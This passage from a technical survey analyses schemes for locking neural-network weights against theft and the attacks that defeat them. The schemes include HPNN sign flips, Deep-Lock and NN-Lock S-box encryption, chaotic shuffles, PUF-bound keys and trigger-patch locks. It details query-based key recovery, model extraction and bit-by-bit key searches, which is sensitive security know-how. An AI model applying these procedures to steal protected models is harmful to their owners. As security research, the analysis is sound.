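Here $|K|$ is the length of the whole key and $c$ is the fraction of its bits that the earlier steps get wrong. But this estimate is also exponential if $c$ stays constant. With $c = 0.02$, the second term is about 250,000 for a 128-bit key and about 2 trillion for a 256-bit key. The attack is fast only if the number of errors stays small as the key gets longer. On the three networks in the dissertation, learning one layer at a time never got more than three bits wrong in any layer.

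The guarantee of correctness depends on a statistical test of the next layer's boundaries. In a fully connected network, a wrong bit moves nearly all of those boundaries, so it should be easy to detect. In a convolutional network, each neuron feeds only a small neighbourhood in the next layer, so one wrong bit might move only a few boundaries, and the layer could pass a majority vote despite the error. Every final key in the reported experiments was correct, but the proof doesn't rule out this failure.

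### Sign recovery without the exponential search

Cryptographers had run into the same missing signs while working on the harder problem of extracting all of a network's weights from a working copy, without a published file. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented a method that recovers each neuron's weights up to an unknown multiple. Only the sign of this multiple matters, because the next layer can compensate for its size. When the layers didn't narrow fast enough, their method had to try every combination of signs in a layer. An HPNN attacker starts from the same position or a slightly better one, since the published file also gives the size of each multiple.

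Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced that search with methods whose running time grows only polynomially. The most general one, called Neuron Wiggle, doesn't try to hold the other neurons still. It picks the small input change that moves the target neuron most and accepts that the others will move a little. Let $e_k$ be the change in neuron $k$ and $c_k$ the effect of that neuron on the output. Starting from a critical point of neuron $j$, a step towards its active side changes the output by

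$$c_j e_j + \sum_{k \neq j} c_k e_k$$

where the sum covers the other active neurons in the layer. An equal step the other way changes it by only

$$-\sum_{k \neq j} c_k e_k$$

because the ReLU blocks the target neuron's contribution. The attacker guesses that the side with the larger change is the active one. This guess can be wrong if the other neurons' contributions oppose the target's, so the attacker repeats it at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote.

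For the CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that a 256-core computer could recover all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes. They used voting for the third to seventh layers and solved systems of equations for the others. The first round of voting got three of 1,280 signs wrong. All three votes had low confidence (one was split 105 to 95), so the attacker would know which neurons to test again.

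The method takes three queries per critical point, or 600 per neuron. The total grows in proportion to the length of the key, so a 196-bit HPNN key would take 117,600 queries. The method also worked on a network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons, where no direction moves one neuron alone. It works less well when a layer is far wider than the narrowest one before it. For ordinary fully connected ReLU networks, though, an HPNN owner can't rely on the 2024 attack's exponential worst case for protection. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction (2024)* later sped up the whole extraction process and found that recovering the signs had become its fastest part.

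### Results on four networks

Li and colleagues tested their full attack on four networks with three key lengths each, and it recovered every key bit in all 12 settings. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the digit reader with 320 hidden neurons, and LeNet also reads digits. ResNet and the vision transformer classify CIFAR-10 photographs. A vision transformer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from patches of a picture. The table compares the full attack with one that learned all the key bits at once and skipped the other steps.

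| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Key bits found by learning alone | Queries, full attack | Time, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100.0% | 156 | 0.18 s |
| MLP | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 252 | 0.25 s |
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 444 | 0.35 s |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 1,166 | 6.48 s |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 1,262 | 7.49 s |
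| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 1,464 | 10.02 s |
| ResNet | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 17,296 | 256 s |
| ResNet | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 28,096 | 347 s |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 122,744 | 1,247 s |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 12,864 | 954 s |
| Vision transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 18,912 | 1,445 s |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 95,808 | 6,705 s |

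The MLP's layers narrow quickly, so the exact procedure recovered its whole key. Its query counts are exactly three per key bit plus 60, presumably for validation. At that rate, a key long enough to protect all 320 hidden neurons would take about 1,000 queries. Having the published weights spares the attacker nearly all the work of extracting a network. Li and colleagues report that the best extraction method they knew of needed more than two million queries to reconstruct part of a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons.

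LeNet took about 1,000 more queries than the MLP because the attacker had to learn the key bits in its second fully connected layer. Learning alone also did well on the shortest keys for both digit classifiers, but it was only slightly better than guessing on ResNet and the vision transformer.

The full attack spent most of its time on those two networks testing and correcting keys, and the number of queries rose faster than the key length. Lengthening the key by 53%, from 128 to 196 bits, multiplied the queries by 4.4 on ResNet and by 5.1 on the vision transformer. Li found a similar jump on AlexNet, an image network with 44 million parameters, where the attack used 2,754 queries for a 128-bit key and 15,258 for a 256-bit key. It spent over three quarters of the 256-bit run testing and correcting the bits of one layer. Three key lengths are too few to predict how hard a 1,000-bit key would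 be to recover, but these increases suggest that the exponential search could become a real obstacle. Even so, the slowest attack in the table took under two hours on a single workstation, which is little protection for a commercial model.

### Wrong keys that do no harm

The wrong-key accuracies are a bigger problem for the lock than the speed of the attack. ResNet scored between 94.9% and 95.2% with a random wrong key, and 95.2% with the right one. A pirate could download the locked file, enter any key and have a network as good as the original for nearly every purpose. The learning attack on ResNet got barely half the key bits right, yet the network still scored at least 95.1% with the recovered key.

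The vision transformer lost a little more accuracy. Its error rate rose from 1.1% with the right key to 2.0% with wrong 196-bit keys. That could matter to a customer who needs the best possible accuracy, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the network.

On these two networks, recovering the exact key mainly helps an attacker who needs an exact copy. The 100% fidelity matters little for piracy, because the lock was already failing before the attack. The MLP and LeNet results are better evidence that the attack defeats a working lock. A wrong 128-bit key made those networks nearly useless, and the attack fully restored them within about ten seconds.

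Chakraborty and colleagues reported much larger drops in accuracy than those seen in ResNet and the vision transformer. Both results can be right if the two groups flipped very different shares of the neurons. A 128-bit key protects 40% of the hidden neurons in the MLP. AlexNet has about 717,000 neurons, so a 256-bit key with one bit per neuron protects fewer than one in 2,000, and wrong keys lowered its accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Li also suspects that AlexNet was more robust because of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

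An owner could protect more neurons to make the network less accurate without the correct key. If each neuron has its own key bit, the key gets longer, but the exact procedure needs only three more queries for each added bit it can reach. The owner could instead let each bit control many neurons, so that a short key flips a large part of the network. But then the attacker needs to read only one neuron for each bit, and can choose one in the first layer, where the exact procedure works best.

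It is less clear why learning alone failed on ResNet and the vision transformer. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the two networks' larger capacity, but they don't test this explanation. The key bits' small effect on accuracy isn't enough to explain the failure, because wrong keys hardly affected AlexNet's accuracy either, and learning alone recovered between 97.2% and 100% of its key bits. Accuracy depends only on which class comes first, and a wrong key can change the probabilities enough to reveal the bits without changing that class.

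### Do the variants fall too?

Li and colleagues claim that their attack also defeats the other locks of this type that they can foresee. They consider three changes an owner might make: replacing negation with another arithmetic operation, letting a key bit alter a single weight or bias, and locking convolutional or pooling layers. They argue that all three reduce to a form the algorithm handles easily. The paper's experiments include none of these changes, so the claim depends on the arguments.

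The argument is strongest for a key bit that alters one weight or bias. Suppose a neuron computes $x_1 - 1$ if its key bit is 0 and $x_1 - 1.5$ if it is 1. The bit then moves the boundary from $x_1 = 1$ to $x_1 = 1.5$, so the attacker can query the chip near both points and see where its output bends. This works well with one key bit per neuron, but 20 bits in the same neuron give about a million possible boundaries, which are slow to check one by one. The attacker could instead measure the direction of the real boundary, as extraction attacks do, and calculate the weights from it, but that is a different procedure from the paper's.

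Multiplication needs more work than the paper suggests. If a key bit of 1 doubles a neuron's pre-activation value, the same side of the boundary stays active, so the three queries reveal nothing. But $\text{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so the attacker can treat the doubling as a change to the neuron's outgoing weights, and Li and colleagues propose to recover the bit from the next layer. In a fully connected network, however, each next-layer neuron depends on all the key bits in the locked layer, so the attacker can't calculate its boundary from one guessed bit. Extraction methods could again help. If a next-layer neuron has published weights of 3 and 5, and the attacker extracts a ratio of 3 to 10 from the chip's responses, the second incoming neuron has a key bit of 1.

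Locking convolutional layers seems to be a poor choice for the owner. The attacker can work on one filter at a time, according to Li, and wrong keys reduce accuracy less than they do in fully connected layers. On LeNet, 64 key bits reduced accuracy by 4.7% in the convolutional layers and by 49.1% in the fully connected layers.

So the claim is plausible for locks that change neurons separately, but two of the three variants may need tools beyond the published algorithm. The claim does not cover locks that scramble every stored weight or locks that shuffle neurons among themselves, the kind Li and colleagues later chose for their own defence, *LLA*. The 2024 paper recommends putting key bits into the accelerator's computing units so that each bit affects more of the output. This is similar to locking multipliers, whose designers struggled to make wrong keys harmful without making them easy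 to eliminate.

### Rounding, smooth activations and label-only answers

The attack needs precise arithmetic. Li assumes 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers and warns that the 16-bit and 8-bit formats now common in industry could make reading key bits and validating them less reliable. Near the value 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so a step of a millionth is lost to rounding, but a larger step may switch other neurons on or off. Voting over many critical points might overcome some of this noise, but neither the paper nor the dissertation tests the attack on low-precision hardware.

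It also needs ReLUs or other activation functions with a sharp bend. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their method doesn't work on smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no critical points, and they leave transformers as an open problem. Li and colleagues tested a vision transformer modified to use ReLUs, so their result gives little evidence about a standard one with smooth activations. The learning step doesn't depend on bends and could still run on such a network, but without the boundary test the attacker couldn't check each layer before moving on.

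An owner could also make the chip return only the top class. Most small steps across a boundary don't change the top class, so the three queries would usually return the same label and reveal nothing. Truncating the scores, which Grailoo and colleagues proposed as a defence against distillation, would also hide many small changes.

Later extraction work has weakened this defence for ReLU networks. The attacker looks for inputs that lie both on a neuron's boundary and on the border between two classes, where the border bends in a way that can be detected from labels alone. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting (2024)* reports recovering every sign in four hidden layers in about 8.5 hours on a 256-core server. *Normal Alignment (2026)* describes a more accurate method that also avoids the exponential search. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic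 Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery (2026)*, the attacker extracted whole networks from labels alone, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. Those networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and collecting the necessary points still took many queries. An HPNN attacker would have an easier task, because the published file already contains the weights that these methods must recover before looking for the signs.

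## Scrambling trained weights: Deep-Lock, chaotic weights and column swaps

HPNN publishes every weight and hides only one sign per protected neuron, so an attacker can undo it with a few queries per neuron. An owner can instead train a network in the ordinary way and then scramble the finished weights. The published weights then mean little without the key, and the owner doesn't have to change the training software. Some of these schemes change the weights' values, some change their positions, and some do both.

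### Deep-Lock and NN-Lock

Deep-Lock, which Alam and Mukhopadhyay first posted in August 2020, changes the values of the weights. It borrows the key schedule and the S-box from the AES cipher. The key schedule expands a short master key into many keys, so that each weight can have its own. The S-box is a fixed public table that replaces each possible byte with another. To lock a weight, the owner combines it with its key and looks up the result in the S-box. To unlock it, the chip looks up the stored value in the inverse table and removes the key.

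A successor followed from Alam, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *NN-Lock*. 小俣 (2025), in *画像分類モデル保護手法のFPGA実装と検証* (a Japanese master's thesis on protecting image classifiers), rebuilt NN-Lock and ran it on an FPGA. The thesis sets out the algorithm for weights stored as whole numbers from −128 to 127, which take up one byte each. If $w$ is a weight, $L$ its key byte and $S$ the S-box, the locked and unlocked values are

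$$w' = S[w \oplus L], \qquad w = S^{-1}[w'] \oplus L$$

where $\oplus$ applies XOR to each pair of bits. For example, take a weight of 5 and a key byte of 87. In binary these are 00000101 and 01010111, and their XOR is 01010010, or 82. The AES S-box maps 82 to 0, so the file contains a 0. The chip turns the 0 back into 82 and then, with the right key byte, into 5. With a key byte of 200 it would get −102.

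A wrong master key does this to nearly every weight, and the errors carry through all the layers. In tests on a two-layer network that reads digits, 小俣 found that the right key restored the original accuracy exactly and a wrong one made it useless.

### The parts of AES that are missing

NN-Lock leaves out most of AES, although the thesis describes it as encrypting the weights with AES. AES with a 128-bit key puts each 16-byte block through ten rounds, which mix the bytes until every output byte depends on every input byte and the whole key. NN-Lock applies one XOR and one table look-up to each byte, without mixing the bytes.

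The S-box isn't secret, so anyone can apply the inverse table to every byte in the file, which leaves $w \oplus L$. The security therefore depends entirely on the key bytes. In the thesis, the key schedule produces 11 round keys of 16 bytes, or 176 key bytes, and the lock repeats them in the same order. The digit reader has 406,528 weights, so each key byte covers about 2,300 of them.

A repeating XOR key is a weak cipher, and trained weights make it easier to break because most of them are close to zero. An attacker could take the 2,300 weights that share a key byte, try all 256 values for that byte, and keep the ones that put most of the weights near zero. The first round key is the master key, so the attacker needs to recover only 16 bytes. Some candidates will be hard to tell apart. For instance, inverting all eight bits of a key byte turns each $w$ into $-w-1$, which barely changes the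 shape of the distribution. But the attacker can derive the other ten round keys from each candidate for the first and test them on the rest of the file.

This attack is inferred from the algorithm and untested, but it would need no oracle or labelled data. It depends on repetition in the key schedule. If the schedule produced fresh, unpredictable bytes for every weight, the XOR alone would be a sound cipher and the S-box would be unnecessary.

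### Chaotic maps

Other designers take their key bytes, or something like them, from chaos theory. A chaotic map is a simple formula that, applied over and over to its own output, gives a sequence that looks random but depends only on its starting value and settings. The usual example is the logistic map:

$$s_{i+1} = \lambda s_i (1 - s_i)$$

With $\lambda = 3.9$ and a starting value of 0.3, the next four numbers are about 0.82, 0.58, 0.95 and 0.18. To scramble four weights $a, b, c, d$, the owner pairs them with these numbers and sorts the numbers from smallest to largest, which puts the weights in the order $d, b, a, c$. Someone with the same starting value and the same $\lambda$ can generate the sequence again and reverse the sorting. A slightly different starting value soon leads to a completely different sequence, so a nearly right key is no help. (It also means that two machines that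 round differently could produce different orders from the same key.)

Chaotic Weights, a 2020 scheme by Lin and colleagues, locks a network by exchanging the positions of its weights. This adds little overhead because the values don't change and the file doesn't grow, but it leaves every value readable. If an owner locks two networks of the same shape with the same key, an attacker who has an unlocked copy of one can unlock the other. Weights stored to many decimal places are nearly all different, so the attacker can see where each one moved in the first network and reverse the same moves in the second. An owner who adapts a public network and leaves some of its layers unchanged also reveals the original order of the weights in those layers. In 2023, Mukherjee and Chakraborty published attacks on two schemes for scrambling weights, one based on a chaotic map and the other on a block cipher.

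In *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022) shuffle the weights with a logistic map, then use a second chaotic map to add a number to each weight or subtract one from it. They repeat the two steps several times. The key comes from a physical unclonable function (PUF) on the customer's device. The provider sends the device a series of challenges and records the responses. When the customer orders a network, the provider picks one challenge and encrypts the weights with the recorded response, so each device gets a differently scrambled file that no other device can unlock.

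The weak point is how they turn the key into starting values. The formula for the first map is

$$s_0 = \frac{k_1 \oplus k_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus k_b}{b}$$

where $k_1$ to $k_b$ are key bits. The XOR of any number of single bits is either 0 or 1, so as printed the formula allows only two starting values, however long the key is. One of them is 0, which the logistic map never leaves, so half of all keys would produce no usable sequence for the shuffle. Similar formulas set four other numbers, for a total of 32 combinations.

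Pan and colleagues may have meant ordinary addition, which would fit the division by $b$ better. A 256-bit key would then produce at most about 336 million combinations of settings, however chaotically the maps behave. An attacker would only have to search those combinations. Testing 100 a second on a few labelled pictures would take 39 days on one machine, and less than a day on 50.

### Fine-tuning from scrambled weights

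After fine-tuning on 10% of the training data, the network that Alam and Mukhopadhyay had locked still did no better than random guessing, but this may be due more to how training works than to the strength of the lock. Training works best from small weights. A byte that has been through an S-box is about equally likely to take any value, so large weights are as common as small ones, and the sums in each layer become far bigger than training is designed to handle. The locked file is therefore a very bad starting point, but an attacker can overwrite every weight with a small random number and train from scratch instead.

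Pan and colleagues ran a similar test and got very different results. They encrypted every layer of a fully connected network (MLP) and a small convolutional network (CNN), which reduced accuracy to about 10%. They then fine-tuned both networks on 10% of the training data.

| Network and data | Original accuracy | After fine-tuning on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 98.49% | 88.13% |
| CNN, MNIST | 99.32% | 96.02% |
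| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 89.64% | 59.17% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 91.57% | 80.06% |

The 96.02% may come entirely from training on the 6,000 labelled digits rather than from the stolen file. A CNN with well-scrambled weights is close to an untrained one, and that many digits are enough to train a decent digit classifier. The difference between the two tests could come from the range of the scrambled values or from the training settings, so it doesn't establish that this lock leaks and Deep-Lock does not.

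### Swapping columns in a binary network

A third way to scramble a network is to move whole neurons. Rajendran and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *IEEE Embedded Systems Letters* for binary neural networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1. These networks suit small devices because they need very little memory and no real multiplication. Designers can store the weights as electrical resistances in resistive memory, which also does the arithmetic in place. This memory keeps its contents when the power is off, so a thief with the right laboratory equipment can read the weights from a stolen device.

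*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme and breaks it. The network reads handwritten digits and has three layers of 512 neurons, followed by ten outputs. Each column of a layer's weight matrix belongs to one neuron. The owner groups the columns into 256 adjacent pairs and gets a 256-bit key from the device's PUF. If a pair's key bit is 1, the owner swaps its two columns, along with the two neurons' scale and shift settings. On the right device, the PUF regenerates the key and the chip swaps the columns back.

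Because a neuron's settings move with it, each swapped neuron still computes what it did before. Its result just arrives in its neighbour's slot in the next layer. Suppose the two neurons output $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a neuron in the next layer gives them the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. The swap changes that neuron's sum from $v_1h_1 + v_2h_2$ to $v_1h_2 + v_2h_1$, a difference of

$$(v_1 - v_2)(h_1 - h_2)$$

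The two weights and two outputs are each +1 or −1, so the difference is zero whenever the weights match or the outputs match. If the values were random, a swap would change only a quarter of the sums. About half the key bits are also 0, which leaves those pairs in their correct positions.

This explains why the lock does so little damage. Rajendran and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 96.04% to 52.96% without the key. In the replication by Basak and colleagues, it fell from 96.45% to an average of 57.99%. A thief without the key therefore still has a network that gets most digits right, compared with 10% for guessing.

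### Finding the key bit by bit

Basak and colleagues assume that the attacker has read the swapped weights out of the memory, knows the network's architecture and has 5,000 labelled digits. The attacker has no working device and can't query the PUF.

1. Start with a key of 256 zeros, which means leaving every pair as it is in the stolen file.
2. Take the first pair. Measure the network's accuracy on the 5,000 digits with the columns as they are and again with the columns swapped.
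3. Keep whichever arrangement gave the higher accuracy.
4. Move on to the next pair, and continue to the end of the key.

Goldstein and colleagues had used the same kind of search on their own lock. One pass takes 512 measurements, but one of the two measurements for each pair repeats the best result so far. An attacker who saved that result would need only 257.

The search works because each correct bit makes the network slightly more accurate. The starting key has about 128 wrong bits and lowers accuracy by about 38 points, an average of 0.3 points per wrong bit. On 5,000 digits, correcting one bit therefore gives about 15 more right answers on average, which is enough for the search to detect. Some pairs affect accuracy much less than others, and the attack is likely to get their bits wrong.

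The attacker can also guess several bits together, in case one bit's effect depends on its neighbours. For blocks of $G$ bits, the search tries all $2^G$ patterns for each block and keeps the best, which takes $2^G \times 256/G$ measurements.

| | Single bits | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 512 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Keys tested | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 57.99% | 57.99% | 54.05% |
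| Accuracy after the attack | 93.47% | 93.63% | 93.92% |
| Key bits correct | 85.14% | 85.63% | 86.99% |
| Average time | 7.26 min | 14.5 min | 59.27 min |

Larger blocks hardly help. Going from single bits to blocks of four doubles the time and corrects about one more of the 256 bits. Blocks of eight look a little better, but the comparison is weak because they were tested on only ten keys, which also started from a lower accuracy.

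The attack recovers a model that is between 2.5 and 3 points less accurate than the original, according to Basak and colleagues' own figures, although they conclude that it comes within 2%. The single-bit attack gives an error rate of 6.53%, nearly twice the original's 3.55%.

The designers claimed that an attacker faces $2^{768}$ possible keys, which assumes an independent 256-bit key for each of the three layers. For convenience, the experiments used one key for all three, so the attack faced only $2^{256}$ possible keys. Sharing the key also made the attack easier because each correct guess repaired three layers at once. With separate keys, one pass would take 1,536 measurements, or about 22 minutes at the same speed, which is still far less work than trying $2^{768}$ keys. However, each bit would have a smaller effect, and the attack would probably get more of them wrong.

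In the scheme's second version, which the attack paper leaves for future work, a 512-bit key determines which columns the owner multiplies by −1. This is HPNN's sign flip applied to a binary network, and the same search could be tried on it.

### What 5,000 labelled digits are worth

As a baseline, Basak and colleagues also trained a new binary network from scratch on 5,000 labelled digits. It reached 59% accuracy, against 93% for the attack, which suggests that the stolen weights added 34 points.

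The 59% is probably not the best an attacker could do. MNIST is one of the easiest datasets in machine learning, and Pan and colleagues got 88.13% with an MLP and 96.02% with a CNN by starting from thoroughly scrambled weights and training on 6,000 digits. Grailoo and colleagues found that their substitute digit classifiers improved little after 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Binary networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, but an attacker who wants a digit classifier has no reason to train a binary one.

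The training recipe may also have weakened the baseline. The original network was trained for ten passes over 60,000 digits in batches of 128, or about 4,700 steps. Ten passes over 5,000 digits would give only about 400. If the baseline used the same ten passes, its training stopped long before it had learned what it could from the data. Against a reasonable baseline, the stolen weights might improve accuracy by a few points or not at all, and an attacker might well do better by training a small CNN than by using the recovered network.

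That doesn't make the lock secure. The attack uses labels only to compare two accuracies, while training a new network has to learn everything from them. The attack's advantage over training should therefore grow on tasks where 5,000 examples are far too few to train a good network. A test on such a task would show much more about the lock's value to its owner than another test on handwritten digits.

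A smaller problem is that the attack chooses every key bit to raise accuracy on the 5,000 digits, which come from the MNIST test set. The reported accuracy is also measured on 5,000 images from that set, apparently the same ones, so it will be somewhat too high. Choosing among 256 swaps can't explain a rise of 35 points, but it could easily explain a difference of 0.16 points between single bits and blocks of four, because larger blocks give the search more chances to fit the quirks of particular images. Measuring accuracy on the other 5,000 test images would have avoided this problem. The share of correct key bits isn't affected, because it is measured against the true key.

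### Partial accuracy as a leak

The length of a key is a poor measure of a lock's strength if a partly correct key gives a partly working network. An attacker can then settle the bits one by one, checking whether each change raises accuracy, and find a 256-bit key in a few hundred trials instead of $2^{256}$. The same argument applies to column swaps and to any other lock in which each wrong key bit does a little damage of its own. This includes locks that shuffle neurons in larger groups, as *LLA* does inside language models, though each group there has many more possible arrangements.

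A sound cipher gives no such signal. Someone who has 127 of the 128 bits of an AES key right gets output as useless as someone who has half of them right, so the accuracy stays at chance until the whole key is correct. Deep-Lock and NN-Lock only partly achieve this. A wrong bit in the master key changes many of the derived key bytes, but a wrong bit in one derived byte changes only one bit of the weights it covers. In the example above, a key byte of 86 instead of 87 would turn the weight 5 into 4.

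A lock that tolerates small errors in the key would be useful, though, because a PUF's responses vary a little with temperature and voltage. If the key comes out one bit wrong, a properly encrypted network fails completely, even for a paying customer. Pan and colleagues deal with this by adding an error-correcting code, which needs extra data and circuitry on the device. A column-swap lock could do without the code, since one wrong bit lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point, but the same tolerance also helps a thief.

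### Binding individual weights to a chip

In *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) encrypt values one at a time, using a key derived from a PUF. They aim to stop a competitor who clones an industrial machine from also copying its neural network. The paper first appeared at a 2024 conference and went online in March 2026.

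The owner randomly picks some of the weights in a layer, sends the PUF a random challenge for each one, and XORs the response with the weight's bits. The device stores the positions and challenges in a separate file. When it loads the network, it repeats the challenges and undoes the XOR. Since every weight has its own key, this resembles a one-time pad, which nobody can break if the key is as long as the message, truly random and never reused. SCCH (2024), the Austrian research centre where the work was done, explains that it chose this method because the cipher mustn't slow the network down much. Dorfmeister and colleagues acknowledge that real PUFs fall somewhat short of true randomness, and they used a simulated one in their tests.

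They tested the method on four small networks, which recognised digits, clothing, spoken commands and the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy dropped markedly when they encrypted only 5% of one layer and approached random guessing at higher shares. They conclude that about 20% is enough, and prefer it to encrypting everything because it saves time. It also saves space, because each encrypted weight needs 12 bytes of extra data. (They put the total for 20% of the digit reader's layer at 2.3 MiB, but 12 bytes for each of about 20,000 weights comes to only a tenth of that.)

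The other 80% of the layer, and all the other layers, are still unencrypted. Accuracy with a wrong key may be low because the key produces huge weights, even if the correct values aren't essential. Half of all random 32-bit floating-point patterns stand for numbers of size 2 or more, some of them astronomically large, while trained weights are usually well below 1. A few thousand weights that large will wreck any layer. An attacker could set them to zero instead. The file of challenges identifies the encrypted weights, and many could be spotted by their size alone. Networks often lose little accuracy when a fifth of the weights in one layer are deleted, so this attack might restore most of the performance without a single PUF response. Dorfmeister and colleagues don't test it.

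Partial encryption also helps an attacker who has data. When Pan and colleagues encrypted only the first layer of their CNN, which has 320 parameters, accuracy on MNIST fell to 32.21%. Fine-tuning on 600 digits brought it back to 93.87%. Encrypting every weight avoids both problems but makes the chip do more work.

### Decrypting during use

However good the cipher, the chip needs the true weights to compute with them, so security also depends on where they are kept in plain form and for how long. Dorfmeister and colleagues decrypt the network once, after loading, and leave it in main memory. They say this protects only against someone who studies the stored file. A thief who can run the machine and dump its memory gets the whole decrypted network. Alam and Mukhopadhyay raised the same objection to software product keys.

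The Japanese thesis compares two FPGA designs that unlock the weights at different points. The first unlocks them as it copies them into the chip's internal memory, where they stay unlocked. The second keeps the weights locked in internal memory, unlocks each one just before using it, and discards the unlocked copy within a clock cycle or two. At the fastest setting, the first took 66 milliseconds per image and the second 79, compared with 64 for a network with no lock. The circuits were about the same size.

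The safer design is therefore about 20% slower, but it protects against someone who takes over the processor that controls the FPGA. 小俣 argues that such an attacker could reconfigure the chip and read its memory, which would expose the whole network in the first design but only locked weights in the second. 小俣 also considers attacks that measure the chip's power use, and judges them impractical because the unlocking circuit draws less than 1% of the total. This is weak evidence, because such attacks typically average over many measurements to pick out small signals, and 小俣 did not try any. The design also doesn't specify where to keep the master key, which would unlock everything.

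Pan and colleagues' device keeps the encrypted weights in outside memory and decrypts them on the chip, one layer at a time. But it also writes each layer's output back to outside memory for the next layer to use, and their procedure includes no step for encrypting those outputs. If they are unencrypted, an attacker who can probe the memory can see every layer's inputs and outputs. Whenever a ReLU neuron's output is positive, it equals the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias, which gives the attacker one linear equation in that neuron's weights and bias. A neuron with 784 inputs has 785 unknowns. If it is active half the time, about 1,600 suitably varied inputs supply enough equations to solve for all of them, and the same inputs work for every neuron in the layer.

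## Locks inside the network: trigger patches, passports and authorised neurons

A network with scrambled weights needs a chip or program to restore them. An owner can instead build the lock from ordinary network parts, so that the locked file runs on any computer and the key is part of the input or a short list of internal settings. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues describe such a lock in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*. The owner edits a few weights in a trained network, without retraining it or using any data. The customer unlocks it by pasting a small secret patch into the corner of every picture.

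### Building the trigger-patch lock

The lock consists of a detector, which responds strongly to the patch, and a disruptor, which spoils the network's answers unless the detector switches it off. For a simple convolutional network, the owner builds both parts in four steps.

1. The owner replaces one filter in a fairly early layer with random weights. This filter is the detector. It has a negative bias, so the ReLU turns weak responses into zero.
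2. The owner takes an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the detector's response at one position. Only the pixels that the filter covers from that position matter, and these become the patch.
3. In every later layer, the owner sets one channel aside to copy the detector's signal forward and cuts its links with the other channels.
4. The owner replaces the output layer's biases with random numbers, then sets the weights from the reserved channel so that the detector's signal cancels the change.

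Let $b$ be the list of original output biases, $r$ the random replacements, and $g$ the strength of the signal when the patch is present. The weights from the reserved channel are

$$q = \frac{b - r}{g}$$

Without the patch, the signal is 0, so the network uses the biases $r$. With the patch, it uses $r + gq$, which equals $b$.

For example, suppose a network with three classes has biases of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the owner replaces them with 8, −5 and 1. The first class's bias is now so large that the network nearly always predicts that class. If the signal is 4, the weights $q$ are −1.975, 1.225 and −0.25. Multiplying these by 4 and adding the results to 8, −5 and 1 gives back the original biases.

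The patch detector can't be too early in the network, where its filter has too few weights to be reliable, or too late, where filters cover more of the picture and the patch would hide too much of it. Object-detection networks need a different design, since they may find a small object without using the corner that holds the patch. Sutton and colleagues give them a squeeze-and-excite block, a common component that averages each channel over the whole picture and uses the averages to rescale the channels. This carries the patch detector's signal to every part of the picture. For a vision transformer, they put the lock in an extra block near the start of the network.

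### Why ordinary pictures don't set off the detector

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If a detector consists of $d$ random weights scaled to length 1, its average squared component along any fixed direction is $1/d$. A 3×3 filter with 64 input channels has 576 weights, so its component along a given direction is typically about 1/24 in size. An ordinary picture therefore produces only a weak response, while the owner's patch produces a strong one because it is designed to line up with the detector.

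Sutton and colleagues turn this into a bound on false alarms. Let $\mu$ be the average input to the detector's layer, $V$ the total variance of those inputs, and $\Delta$ the response that counts as an alarm. For large $d$, the probability that a random detector responds this strongly to a random ordinary input is at most about

$$\frac{V}{d\,(\Delta - \lVert\mu\rVert)^2}$$

provided that $\Delta$ is larger than $\lVert\mu\rVert$, the length of $\mu$. With 576 weights, $V = 1$ and a threshold 3 above $\lVert\mu\rVert$, the bound is about 0.02%.

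A second theorem is for an owner who has already chosen a detector and wants to check it on real data. If $n$ out of $m$ samples set it off, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$1 - \max_{\varepsilon > 0}\left(\frac{m-n}{m} - \varepsilon\right)\left(1 - 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

This comes to about 4.3% with no alarms in 2,000 samples, and about 0.23% with none in a million. In the experiments with detectors alone, no ordinary picture produced a stronger response than the trigger.

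Both results are about pictures drawn from ordinary data. They mean that a thief won't unlock the network by accident, but they don't cover a thief who designs a picture to unlock it, as the owner did.

### Accuracy with and without the patch

Sutton and colleagues locked two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two object detectors, SSDLite and Faster-RCNN. They report accuracies only in plots, averaged over 50 random detectors per layer for the classifiers and 40 for the object detectors. They say the unlocked networks performed close to the originals in all cases, though Faster-RCNN lost some performance, apparently because the patch didn't fully switch off the disruptor.

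They quantify only one related loss of accuracy, from adding a detector without a disruptor. In Swin-b, a type of vision transformer, this lowered accuracy by 0.55% on average and by 1.4% in the worst layer.

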